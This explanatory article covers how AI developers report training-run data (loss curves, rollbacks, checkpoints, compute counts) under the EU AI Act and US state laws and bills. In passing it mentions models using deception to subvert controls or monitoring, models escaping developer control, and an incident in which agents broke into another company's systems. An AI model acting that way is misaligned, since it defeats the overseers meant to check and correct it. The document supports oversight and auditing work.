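# Reporting AI training-run dynamics to regulators and third-party auditors

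## What a training run records, and who asks to see it

Training-run reporting is the disclosure, to people outside an AI company, of what happened while the company trained a model. A training run is the computation that turns an initial network into a trained model. For the largest language models, it uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months and leaves a long record of how much computing the developer used, how the model's error fell, which machines broke, and what the partly trained model could do. Companies keep most of this record private. When OpenAI published one series of error figures in November 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer responded with his own company's figures. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that labs rarely share this kind of data.

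Some laws now require developers to report parts of a training run's record, and outside safety researchers want to see more of it. How useful such a report can be depends on what the record contains.

### How a run proceeds

A language model is a network of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). At each training step, the software runs a batch of text, often millions of tokens, through the network and computes the loss. The loss is the average of −ln p over the batch, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A confident correct prediction gives a loss near zero, and a probability of one half gives 0.69. The software then computes the gradient, which gives how fast and in which direction the loss would change if each weight were increased slightly.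 An optimiser (an update rule that also keeps running averages of recent gradients) then adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss. Pretraining, the longest stage, repeats this step hundreds of thousands or millions of times.

*Manacá-1B* (2026) documents a small Brazilian-Portuguese model whose training log is easy for a newcomer to read. The training loss began at 11.41, the loss a model would get by giving equal probability to each of about 90,000 tokens, and ended at 2.48. Every 1,000 steps, the developers also measured the loss on held-out text, which was not used for training. The held-out loss never turned upward and finished at 2.07, which suggests that the model was not merely memorising its training data. Raising e to the power of this loss gives a perplexity of 7.96, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Developers use the terms "loss" and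 "perplexity" loosely. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) treats them as equivalent, which they are for ranking models, but a report has to state which one each figure is.

Training continues after pretraining. The fullest public account of a large run is *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), which covers six language models from a university in Abu Dhabi, together with their logs, data and code. The largest model has 375 billion parameters. Its pretraining used 15.1 trillion tokens, and "mid-training" used about 1.9 trillion more, with the same objective but longer and more carefully chosen documents. Reinforcement learning (RL) came next. In RL, the model acts in an environment such as a search engine or a simulated user, a program scores the outcome, and the updates favour behaviour that scored well. The team ran RL in parallel for five kinds of work, merged the resulting sets of weights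 into one model, and finished with further training on demonstrations.

A single product can come from a few related training runs, so a reporting form needs to list the stages it covers. The choice of stages matters because the pretraining loss does not depend on the RL stage, as Kaplan points out, and a model learns to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant during RL.

### What developers log anyway

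Large training runs fail often. Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 16,384 chips and counted 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, about one every three hours, according to *MoFa* (2025). Developers therefore save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at different points in training. A full checkpoint also holds the optimiser's state and the random seeds, so that the job can resume where it stopped. The *K2-Horizon* team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps, but later deleted most of them to limit storage, usually keeping one per 5,000 steps.

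Besides failures and restarts, a developer normally logs the loss at every step, the gradient norm (the overall size of the gradient) and the scores of selected checkpoints on standard tests. The same group's earlier report, *K2-V2* (2025), also includes the size of the weights. Engineers watch these numbers mainly for loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the loss that may pass within a few steps or ruin the run. They usually respond to a bad spike with a rollback, returning to an earlier checkpoint and trying again. *COPUS* (2026) reports that Google's PaLM run had roughly 20 spikes, and that its engineers went back about 100 steps each time and skipped the data associated with the spike.

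Rollbacks complicate the record. The loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18 near step 199,555 in the first phase of the *K2-Horizon* flagship's pretraining. The run resumed repeatedly from step 199,500, and of the six attempts that reached step 199,538, five spiked there again. Going back to step 196,000 fixed this, but the problem returned later, and the run restarted from the checkpoint at step 200,500 more than forty times before a deeper rollback got it past the problem. In all, the flagship's pretraining needed 40 rollbacks.

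A run like this includes both an accepted trajectory, the chain of segments that led to the final model, and branches that the team abandoned. In the flagship's first phase, *K2-Horizon* reports 83 spike episodes on the accepted trajectory and 184 on abandoned branches. A developer who published only the accepted trajectory's curve would show fewer than a third of these episodes, even though the curve would be accurate for the final model.

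Even the complete log has limits. In the flagship run, the gradient norm gave almost no warning of spikes. It carried a signal only in the last ten steps before a spike, by which time the spike may already have begun. The loss can also rise when the model has not got worse, as it did between the flagship's two phases of pretraining. The average loss rose from 0.88 to 1.10 and ended the second phase at 0.98, still above where the first had left off. The team had changed the mixture of data (and reset the optimiser), and losses on different data are not comparable.

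Auditors should worry more about the reverse case, in which test scores fall but the loss doesn't spike. This happened partway through mid-training, when the 3.7-billion-parameter model's scores fell by about 28 percentage points on a test of general knowledge and 15 on school mathematics. Both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint the team tested. The team doesn't name a cause, and a fault in the testing would look much the same, but someone with only the loss curve would have had no reason to investigate.

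### What takes extra work

Structural monitoring means measuring a network during training to detect changes in its internal organisation that the loss may not show. Ordinary training logs don't include these measurements, so someone has to decide to take them, using checkpoints that still exist.

There is fair evidence that training has detectable stages. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) compared models' predictions with simple statistics of text. Early in training, the predictions come to follow how common each word is. Later, they follow word frequency less closely and track longer sequences, up to five words. This evidence comes from the models' outputs, and anyone with the checkpoints can collect it with little compute. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) looks inside the network, using five stages that earlier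 research had found in a small language model. In the first two, the model learns common pairs of tokens and then longer patterns. In the third and fourth, it forms components that let it refer back to earlier text. The fifth appeared as a distinct stage, but the researchers did not determine what mainly changed in it.

Measurements of this sort require more than reading the weights. *Embryology* drew 100 samples from each of four chains of small random moves around the trained weights and recorded how the model responded. To find stage boundaries, researchers also use the local learning coefficient, which measures how degenerate the loss surface is around the current weights.

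### An example run

The worked numbers from here on belong to one invented training run. The model's size is plausible, as a comparison with the 32-billion-parameter model in *K2-Horizon* shows.

| | Example run (invented) | 32B model in *K2-Horizon* (real) |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | dense (every weight works on every token) | dense |
| Parameters | 10¹¹ | 3.5 × 10¹⁰ |
| Pretraining tokens | 1.5 × 10¹³ | 2.2 × 10¹³ |
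| Steps | 10⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁶ |
| Tokens per step | 1.5 × 10⁷ | 2.0 × 10⁷ |
| Checkpoint interval | 100 steps | about 250 steps |
| Segments between checkpoints | 10,000 | about 4,400, before deletions |

The invented developer is more careful than most real ones, since it saves more often and, unless a later example changes this, deletes nothing.

### Total, trajectory and transcript

A developer could hand over three very different things under the name of a training report.

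A total is a single figure for the whole run, usually training compute, which is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train the model. It is easy to compare with a limit and reveals little about the training method. It also contains no information about the order of events, so a stable run and a run with forty rollbacks can have the same total.

A trajectory shows how a quantity moved during the run. For the example run, a full loss trajectory has a million values and would take up about four megabytes, small enough to attach to an email. A falling curve that plots one loss value per model is not a trajectory in this sense. For example, OpenAI published one loss value for each of 13 models, which Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examine in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Plotted against release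 dates, those values show the company's progress over four years, but not what happened during any one run.

A transcript is enough to repeat the run, in whole or in part. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) introduced the idea, proposing that developers store the training data, settings and intermediate checkpoints of each model. Repeating the run also requires the order of the data, the code and the random seeds. At two bytes per weight, the weights in one checkpoint of the example run take up 200 gigabytes, so its 10,000 checkpoints take up 2 petabytes. A transcript also contains nearly all of the company's trade secrets.

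An outsider who receives only a total or a trajectory has to trust the numbers the developer typed or exported. A transcript is bulkier, but it lets an auditor repeat a segment of training and compare the result with the next checkpoint. This is harder than it sounds because, as *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) stresses, the same code and data can produce different weights on a second run.

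### The public, the regulator and the auditor

The public has no power to demand records and sees only what companies choose to release or what a law makes them publish. Outside researchers mostly want to know how fast the field is moving and whether developers are keeping their promises. Competitors can also see anything released to the public. Pachocki concedes that OpenAI's loss figures give rivals a clearer picture of where the company stands, but he published them because he thought shared safety measures were more urgent. The K2 team can be almost completely open partly because openness is the purpose of its project, so it would be a poor guide to what a commercial laboratory will volunteer.

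A regulator can compel disclosure and punish false statements. To check whether a run crossed a legal compute threshold, it needs only an honest total for the compute used. Other rules require more information because, as Shavit observes, training a beneficial model and training one for criminal misuse take the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. His list of what a regulator could try to verify therefore includes properties of the training data, the share of steps that used RL, and the finished model's test scores. He also assumes that a developer may gain by breaking a rule but will break it only if it can still appear compliant. Most developers are presumably better than that, but a regulator can't use a reporting scheme that works only for honest developers to identify which ones are honest.

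Auditors under contract see more than the public does, on terms the company has agreed to. The newest kind is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing, staff-like access inside an AI company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, of November 2026, named four organisations for this role. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), one of them will place six people in the company for four months to look for attempts by models to subvert the mechanisms that keep them under control. Among other things, the evaluators will examine whether training itself rewards such attempts. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower job, a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers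 said the programme falls far short of the access OpenAI had promised.

Regulators and auditors both want to know two things that they cannot learn from a total. The first is whether something unexpected emerged partway through the run, such as an ability or habit that the developer had not planned for and may not have noticed. The second is whether the developer's account is true. Aguirre and Millet argue that even a developer with no bad intent has reasons to under-report how much training went into a model and how many unplanned changes it took to get a working product.

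Structural monitoring might give training-run reports useful information that people outside the company could check. It can locate a stage boundary in the middle of a run, which might appear where the loss curve is smooth. If the developer has kept the checkpoint, somebody else can in principle repeat the measurement. But the fifth stage in *Embryology* shows that researchers can locate a boundary without being able to say what it means, and the measurements depend on sampling settings that the developer would normally choose.

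## What laws and bills require developers to report about training

The European Union's AI Act and the newer laws of California, New York and Illinois all use total training compute to determine which developers they cover. The AI Act requires developers to describe how they trained the model. The state laws barely address training and focus on the risks of the finished model. None of the four requires a developer to hand over a loss curve, a list of rollbacks or a structural measurement. A regulator who wants more has to rely on a few broadly worded provisions or on promises in developers' own safety policies.

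The example run's pretraining takes about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual estimate, which the next section explains. The European threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP and the American one is 10²⁶. If reinforcement learning and other later stages added a little over 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to notify the European Commission, but the model would be at only about a tenth of the American threshold.

### The EU's AI Act

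The AI Act applies to companies that put general-purpose AI models (those able to perform a wide range of tasks) on the EU market. Article 51 places a model in a stricter class of "models with systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities". The article presumes that a model has these capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP.

Article 52 then gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission, starting when the model meets the condition or when the developer knows that it will. Companies budget compute before a large run starts, so they usually know in advance, and the notice may fall due before training has finished. The notice must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition, and a compute figure should be enough. The developer may also argue in the notice that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk.

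Article 53 requires technical documentation for every general-purpose model except free and open-source ones without systemic risk, and Annex XI lists the contents. On training, the developer has to describe:

- the training methods and main design choices, with the reasons for them
- the type, origin and amount of the data, and how the company selected it
- the compute, the training time and the energy used

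Annex XI's entry on compute ends with "other relevant details related to the training". Of the provisions in force, this is the one a regulator could most plausibly read as covering a loss curve. But the phrase follows compute and training time, which are both totals, so a developer who left the curve out would have a reasonable defence. For models with systemic risk, Annex XI also requires the results of evaluations and a description of any adversarial testing, alignment and fine-tuning, so the documentation also covers the later stages of training, again as description.

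Most of this stays with the developer until somebody asks for it. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can request the documentation at any time. Article 53 also requires every developer to publish a summary of the content used for training.

Article 91 lets the Commission request the documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. It could request a loss log or a list of rollbacks, provided it tied the request to a duty. The most likely duty is in Article 55, which requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks from developing a model as well as from using it. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself if the documents are insufficient or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and request access through an API or other technical means, including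 source code.

The Act does not make clear whether access to "the model" includes its earlier checkpoints. It also does not require developers to keep those checkpoints, which may matter more in practice. A commercial developer who deleted most of them, as the *K2-Horizon* team did, would have little to show an evaluator who asked a year later when an ability first appeared.

Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, a developer who intentionally or negligently answers a request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a developer who refuses access for an evaluation. The provision covers wrong information of any kind, so it would apply to a doctored loss log, even though no article requires developers to submit loss logs unless asked.

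According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties took effect on 2 August 2025 for models released on or after that date, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### Trigger points in the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, but developers who don't sign must show compliance by other means. Three of the Code's documents are relevant to training.

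The first is the Model Documentation Form, which turns the requirements of Annex XI into standard fields. It covers the model's architecture and size, the training method and the reasons for it, the datasets, compute and energy use, and other matters such as licences and intended uses. A signatory completes the Form before release, keeps it current and stores it for at least ten years. The Form has no field for changes during the run.

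The second is the Safety and Security Model Report, which signatories send to the AI Office before releasing a model with systemic risk and update as the risks change. It describes how the developer identified, analysed and reduced the risks, how the model behaves, and what outside evaluators found. It also covers changes in the wider risk landscape, and the Code mentions scaling laws that suggest new ways of improving models as an example. A scaling law relates compute to loss or capability across many runs, so this is the closest the Code comes to loss data. A developer could also include structural measurements that support its case that the model is safe to release, though it is not obliged to make them.

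The third document, the Safety and Security Framework, is more promising. It sets out how the company manages systemic risk across all its models, and it must name and justify "trigger points", the points during and after development when the company will run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, than the full assessment it must complete before release. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's summary of the Code, a company may define trigger points by time, training compute, development milestones, user access, the compute available when the model runs, or the model's "affordances", such as the tools it can use. If an evaluation raises concerns, the company must widen the assessment, and it may continue development only if it finds the risk acceptable.

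The Code's wording seems to allow a stage boundary to serve as a trigger point. A framework could name "the detection of a stage boundary" as a development milestone and give the rule for detecting it, although "development milestones" normally suggests events that the developer has planned, such as the end of pretraining, rather than ones it discovers. This use would be consistent with the Code's purpose, since trigger points exist to catch changes in a model before the full assessment.

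Suppose the developer in the example run schedules a lighter evaluation every 10²⁴ FLOP. Each step uses 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the evaluations are about 111,000 steps apart. If a stage boundary occurs at step 350,000, soon after the third evaluation, the next evaluation comes about 94,000 steps, or 940 checkpoints, after the boundary.

With a structural trigger, the team would also estimate the local learning coefficient at every tenth checkpoint and run an extra evaluation if five estimates in a row fell outside a preset range. It would then test the model about 5,000 steps after the boundary. This assumes the change is large compared with the noise in the estimates, which the developer would have to establish first.

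A trigger is useful even for a boundary that nobody can interpret, like the fifth stage in *Embryology*. The team can act on the trigger knowing only that something has changed, then use the evaluation to look for what it was.

The Code requires a signatory to justify its trigger points, and structural triggers would be hard to justify because *Embryology* studied a small language model. A developer would need evidence that boundaries in a much larger model tend to coincide with changes in ability or behaviour that matter for risk. Without that evidence, structural triggers are defensible as an addition to compute triggers, because a false alarm would lead to only one extra evaluation. They are a poor replacement for compute triggers, because a missed boundary would mean no evaluation.

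The developer would also have to fix the sampling settings and the range before the run. Otherwise, it could adjust them until the trigger never went off. The Code helps a little, because a signatory must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model above the threshold, and must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. For a long run, the AI Office could therefore have the rule before training ended.

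### The US federal duty of 2023 to 2025

The United States briefly had a federal rule about training runs in progress. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, used the Defense Production Act to make companies report on powerful "dual-use foundation models". Until the Commerce Department defined the models differently, the duty applied to those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Companies had to report any "ongoing or planned activities" in training such models, how they protected the training process and the weights, and how the models performed in adversarial tests.

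In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make this routine. Each quarter, a company would have told the Bureau about any training run above the threshold that it planned for the next six months. The Bureau would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer.

Neither the order nor the proposed rule mentioned loss curves or checkpoints. But the Bureau would have written the questions, so it could have asked about a run's progress without a new law. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Department had finalized the rule. The state laws kept the figure of 10²⁶ operations but not the duty to report runs before and during training.

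### California, New York and Illinois

California was the first state to act. Governor Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and convened a working group, whose recommendations became SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. An analysis for the California State Assembly called it "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. The act was adopted on 29 September 2025, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. New York's RAISE Act followed that December, and an amendment signed in March 2026 brought it close to California's law. In July 2026, Governor Pritzker signed SB 315, which made Illinois the first state to require yearly independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

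The amended text in New York State Senate's *S. 8828* is a good guide to all three. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun training one. The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

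Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives the developer's website and contact details, the release date, the model's languages and types of output, its intended uses, and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outsiders were involved in them. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model escaping its developer's control.

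The transparency report contains no facts about training, not even the compute figure, although the whole law depends on it. A developer determines for itself whether it has passed 10²⁶ operations, and no provision requires it to send the calculation to anyone.

*Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins, compares the three laws.

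| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 (registration); 1 January 2028 (frameworks and audits) |
| Compute threshold | more than 10²⁶ operations | same | same |
| Training facts in the transparency report | none | none | none |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | every three months, to the Office of Emergency Services | every three months, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | every three months, to the state's emergency management agency |
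| Report of a critical safety incident | within 15 days | within 72 hours | within 72 hours |
| Registration of large developers | none | every two years | every year |
| Independent audit | none | none | every year |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | same as New York |

In all three states, the incident deadline shortens to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

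Two of these duties could cover events during training. The summaries of risk from internal use might do so if a developer used a partly trained checkpoint, for example to write code, while the run continued. But the duty is to summarise assessments, so how much the state learns depends on what the developer chose to assess.

The incident reports are more relevant to training. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident involve actual harm, such as a death after model weights are stolen. The fourth occurs when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to elicit such deception does not count. Engineers could well discover this fourth kind of incident during reinforcement learning.

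Whether developers would have to report deception discovered during training may depend on when they discover it. Under the New York text, a company becomes a frontier developer once it starts a run in which it intends to use more than 10²⁶ operations, but a frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than that number. On a literal reading, a run planned for 2 × 10²⁶ operations does not involve a frontier model until halfway through, so developers would have no duty to report deception discovered before then. A regulator might well reject this reading, since the definition of a developer is based on intended compute, but the text leaves room for it.

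New York's registration rules might also let the state require information about training. Large developers must file a disclosure statement that gives names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the same section says it must contain "all the information required by the office". If the office read those words broadly, it might require a compute figure for each model, or more. The developer would argue that the listed items concern identity and ownership, and that the general words should not cover much else. I would not expect the phrase to support a demand for loss curves.

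### False statements and promises in frameworks

New York and California both prohibit frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about how they carry out their own safety frameworks. These prohibitions don't apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

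These rules leave most of the training record unprotected. If a company published a false loss curve in California, the state would have to show that the curve was misleading about catastrophic risk. It could do so for a curve offered as evidence that a model was too weak to be dangerous, but hardly for one that only hid forty rollbacks. The civil penalties also apply only to large developers, according to the New York State Senate text, although the first prohibition covers smaller ones as well. The office may act separately on false information in New York's disclosure statement, after notice and a hearing.

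State penalties are small compared with European ones. One false statement could cost a company with €10 billion in turnover up to €300 million in the EU, but only up to $1 million in California. Bad publicity and the risk of other lawsuits probably deter large companies more than the state penalties do.

The most practical way to bring training records under the state laws is through the developers' own frameworks. A large developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it manages the risks of internal use and how it responds to incidents. Failing to follow the published framework is a violation. If a developer committed in its framework to a structural measurement every 10,000 steps and an evaluation after each stage boundary, the law would require it to do both.

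Illinois would also require independent audits. From January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later, an auditor must assess each year whether the company has substantially complied with the law. According to Latham & Watkins, the auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for this and must describe any material deviation, the audit's methods and the information reviewed. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The company publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. An auditor could reasonably ask to see the measurements if the company's framework included a promise about checkpoints, but would otherwise have a much weaker reason to examine the training logs.

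An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030 (CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025), but legislators removed the provision before the bill passed.

When duties come from a developer's own framework, the developer can be punished for breaking a specific promise but mostly not for promising little, so a cautious lawyer will advise vague wording. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three states, argues that mandatory transparency is still the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That is a fair point about training records, since a statute written around pretraining loss would already miss much of what models learn in reinforcement learning. But if a law names no measurements, developers will report only the ones they choose to.

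In *Trust but Verify*, a study of SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) consider, among other questions, how specific the frameworks should be. They describe the law as a way of producing evidence. Companies, which hold most of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the grounds for them, while public bodies gain the means to check the companies' claims. They want California to build up the organisations that evaluate models, to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also argue that early choices, including which companies the law covers and how officials sort through incident reports, will shape the system for years.

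The study's main recommendations do not concern training records, but the first would have to be carried out before anyone could seriously check those records, because a state office that received 10,000 checkpoints today would need outside help even to open them in a useful way.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether any recent incident met SB 53's threshold for a report, such as the attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Companies voluntarily disclosed most of what the public knows about such incidents. White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* reports that California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI, alleging that it failed to secure and monitor its models properly during testing.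 His office is also monitoring compliance with SB 53.

### Bills that could add to these duties

Three bills would go further. None was law as of 8 December 2026, and the text of each could change.

**The federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925).** Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced this bill on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes a structure much like that of the state laws. The bill would apply above 10²⁶ operations, a threshold the government could adjust by rule. Large developers would publish safety frameworks and report incidents, and the very largest would have to hire licensed "independent verification organizations" to continually assess their governance, monitoring and safeguards. An under secretary in the Commerce Department would license these organisations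 and write the minimum requirements for frameworks.

That last power matters most because a federal rule could require every framework to include structural monitoring or checkpoint retention, which no state law now does. The bill looks unlikely to pass for now. In December, White described Congress as seemingly unable to compromise on AI rules, and the bill will lapse if it has not passed by the end of this Congress on 3 January 2027. Meanwhile, the federal government has a voluntary process for reviewing new frontier models, which President Trump set up by executive order in June 2026.

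Bauer-Kahan introduced **California's AB 1, the ASSURE Act**, on 7 December 2026 to strengthen SB 53. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *RTFB* that the bill would lower the compute threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP. The example run would then be covered if its later stages used enough compute. The bill would also replace the revenue test for large developers with a test of whether they spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. Developers would have 24 hours to report a critical safety incident, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The bill would also expand the definition of an incident to cover the loss-of-control cases of summer 2026.

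The bill would require developers to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, which would make the first required assessment earlier, from release to some point near the end of the training run. The state would also assign embedded evaluators to large developers. Bauer-Kahan's summary includes no duty to file loss or structural data, but an evaluator working inside the company could ask for them. A later section covers how much an evaluator may see. Mowshowitz supports the bill and expects its drafters to fix some technical problems, so details such as the threshold may change.

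Senator Josh Becker introduced California's **SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act**, on the same day, with the attorney general as a sponsor. It is the only one of the three bills that would require developers to report regularly on compute. Large frontier developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide compute among reducing risk, research and development, and serving customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Independent evaluators would verify the reports.

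The figures would have direct consequences because the bill would cap the compute that companies use to build more capable systems. The Office of Emergency Services could also set limits, require a minimum share for reducing risk, and delay the internal use of models that automate AI research. It would have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options before taking any of these steps. A company close to a limit would have a strong reason to relabel ordinary research as safety work, so the independent check matters more here than in a report that only informs the public.

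Monthly compute reports would track the whole company's compute use over time, rather than that of a single training run. If the example run's pretraining took three months, its compute would be counted in three monthly figures for research and development, along with that of every other experiment the company ran. Nobody could tell from these figures when the loss spiked or whether the model's internal organisation changed. However, they should include the compute used on abandoned branches, which a figure for the finished model can leave out.

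## Counting training compute and showing that none was left out

Two honest developers could report different compute totals for the same run because they used different methods or disagreed about which work to include. Even with an accurate count for one model, a regulator would know nothing about a second model that the company never mentioned.

### Two ways to count

The European Commission (2025) describes two methods for counting training compute in an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement of the AI Act on them.

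The architecture-based method works from the design of the model. For a dense language model, the Commission gives the approximation

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from the arithmetic of a training step. For each token, the network multiplies every weight by an input and adds the result to a sum, which makes two operations per weight. Computing the gradient takes about four more. For the example run's pretraining, this gives

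6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the weights, so P should be the number of weights used for each token.

The formula also omits part of the computation for attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones. This part grows with the length of text the model processes at once. A model of the example's size might have 80 layers and a width of 10,000, with 10,000 numbers representing each token inside the network. Processing 8,000 tokens at a time would then add about 7% to the count. Processing 130,000 at a time, as a developer might do when training on long documents, would roughly double the count for those tokens. A footnote in the guidelines treats the omission as negligible if the number of parameters is well above a twelfth of the number of tokens processed at once. Every large model passes that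 test, even when the omission is large, so a useful test would use the model's width instead of its number of parameters.

The hardware-based method works from the machines:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is the time in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed and U is the utilisation, the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve. Suppose the example run used 16,384 chips, as Meta did for Llama 3, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, close to the 989 trillion that the Commission uses for Nvidia's H100. At 40% utilisation, the chips would perform about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second and finish pretraining in about 1.4 million seconds, or 16 days. With 2,900 chips, the run would take three months to perform the same total FLOP.

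Each method can expose errors in the other. If the developer reported 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP but its logs showed the 16,384 chips at work for 24 days, the hardware count would be about 1.4 × 10²⁵. The gap could have an innocent explanation, such as long stoppages or many rollbacks, but the developer would have to provide it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends that developers report both counts. It also recommends that their notifications to the Commission include the duration of training, the number and type of chips, the expected utilisation and the basic architecture, which is enough for an official to redo the calculations.

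This comparison can't reveal errors in the architecture-based count if the utilisation figure was derived from that same count. Engineers often calculate utilisation by dividing the architecture-based count by the most computation the chips could have done in the time. If the developer puts that figure into the hardware formula, the two counts will agree even when both are wrong. An auditor should ask for readings from the chips' own performance counters, or at least for the logged training speed at several points in the run.

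Peak speed can also mislead, because it depends on the number format. Many chips perform 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. A developer who trained in 8-bit but used the 16-bit peak speed could report half the true figure.

### What belongs in the count

The European Commission applies the 10²⁵ threshold to cumulative compute. As a general rule, developers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities, which clearly includes pretraining and fine-tuning.

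Generating synthetic data (training text that a model writes) also counts, unless the data are publicly accessible. The developer must include the compute for samples it generated and discarded. If it generated 100 samples and trained on the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100, since it needed all of them to find the ten. The rule is awkward to apply because a company may generate a large dataset once and use parts of it in several models, and the annex doesn't say how to divide the compute between them.

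When a developer merges several sets of weights into one model, it counts the compute used to train each set. All five parallel reinforcement learning runs in *K2-Horizon* would therefore count.

The guidelines leave out several kinds of work:

- evaluations and adversarial testing, which only diagnose the model
- exploratory research and failed experiments that contributed only lessons for the staff
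- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score outputs during RL
- the training of a larger "parent" model that a smaller one learns to imitate, a technique called distillation
- calculations that the chips repeat to save memory

The annex does not mention the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning, but the rule for synthetic data seems to cover them, because they are text that the model generates and then learns from. Suppose the example model generates 3 × 10¹² tokens of attempts and the developer trains it on half of them. Generation takes two operations per weight for each token, and training takes six.

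The guidelines exclude small trial runs that failed but do not mention abandoned branches of the main run. Those branches probably do not count under the guidelines, because the developer later threw away the weights they changed. The hardware method still includes them unless someone subtracts the time. The table assumes forty rollbacks of 1,000 steps each.

| Part of the example run | Calculation | FLOP | In the count? |
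|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, accepted steps | 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ | 9.0 × 10²⁴ | yes |
| RL, generating attempts | 2 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹² | 0.6 × 10²⁴ | yes, on the reading above |
| RL, training on half of them | 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹² | 0.9 × 10²⁴ | yes |
| Abandoned branches | 40,000 steps × 9 × 10¹⁸ | 0.36 × 10²⁴ | probably not |

RL adds 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which brings the total to 1.05 × 10²⁵ and takes the model past the European threshold. If the developer left out the compute used to generate attempts, the total would be 9.9 × 10²⁴, just below the threshold. A regulator who received only the total could not tell whether the developer had included that compute.

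### The 30% margin

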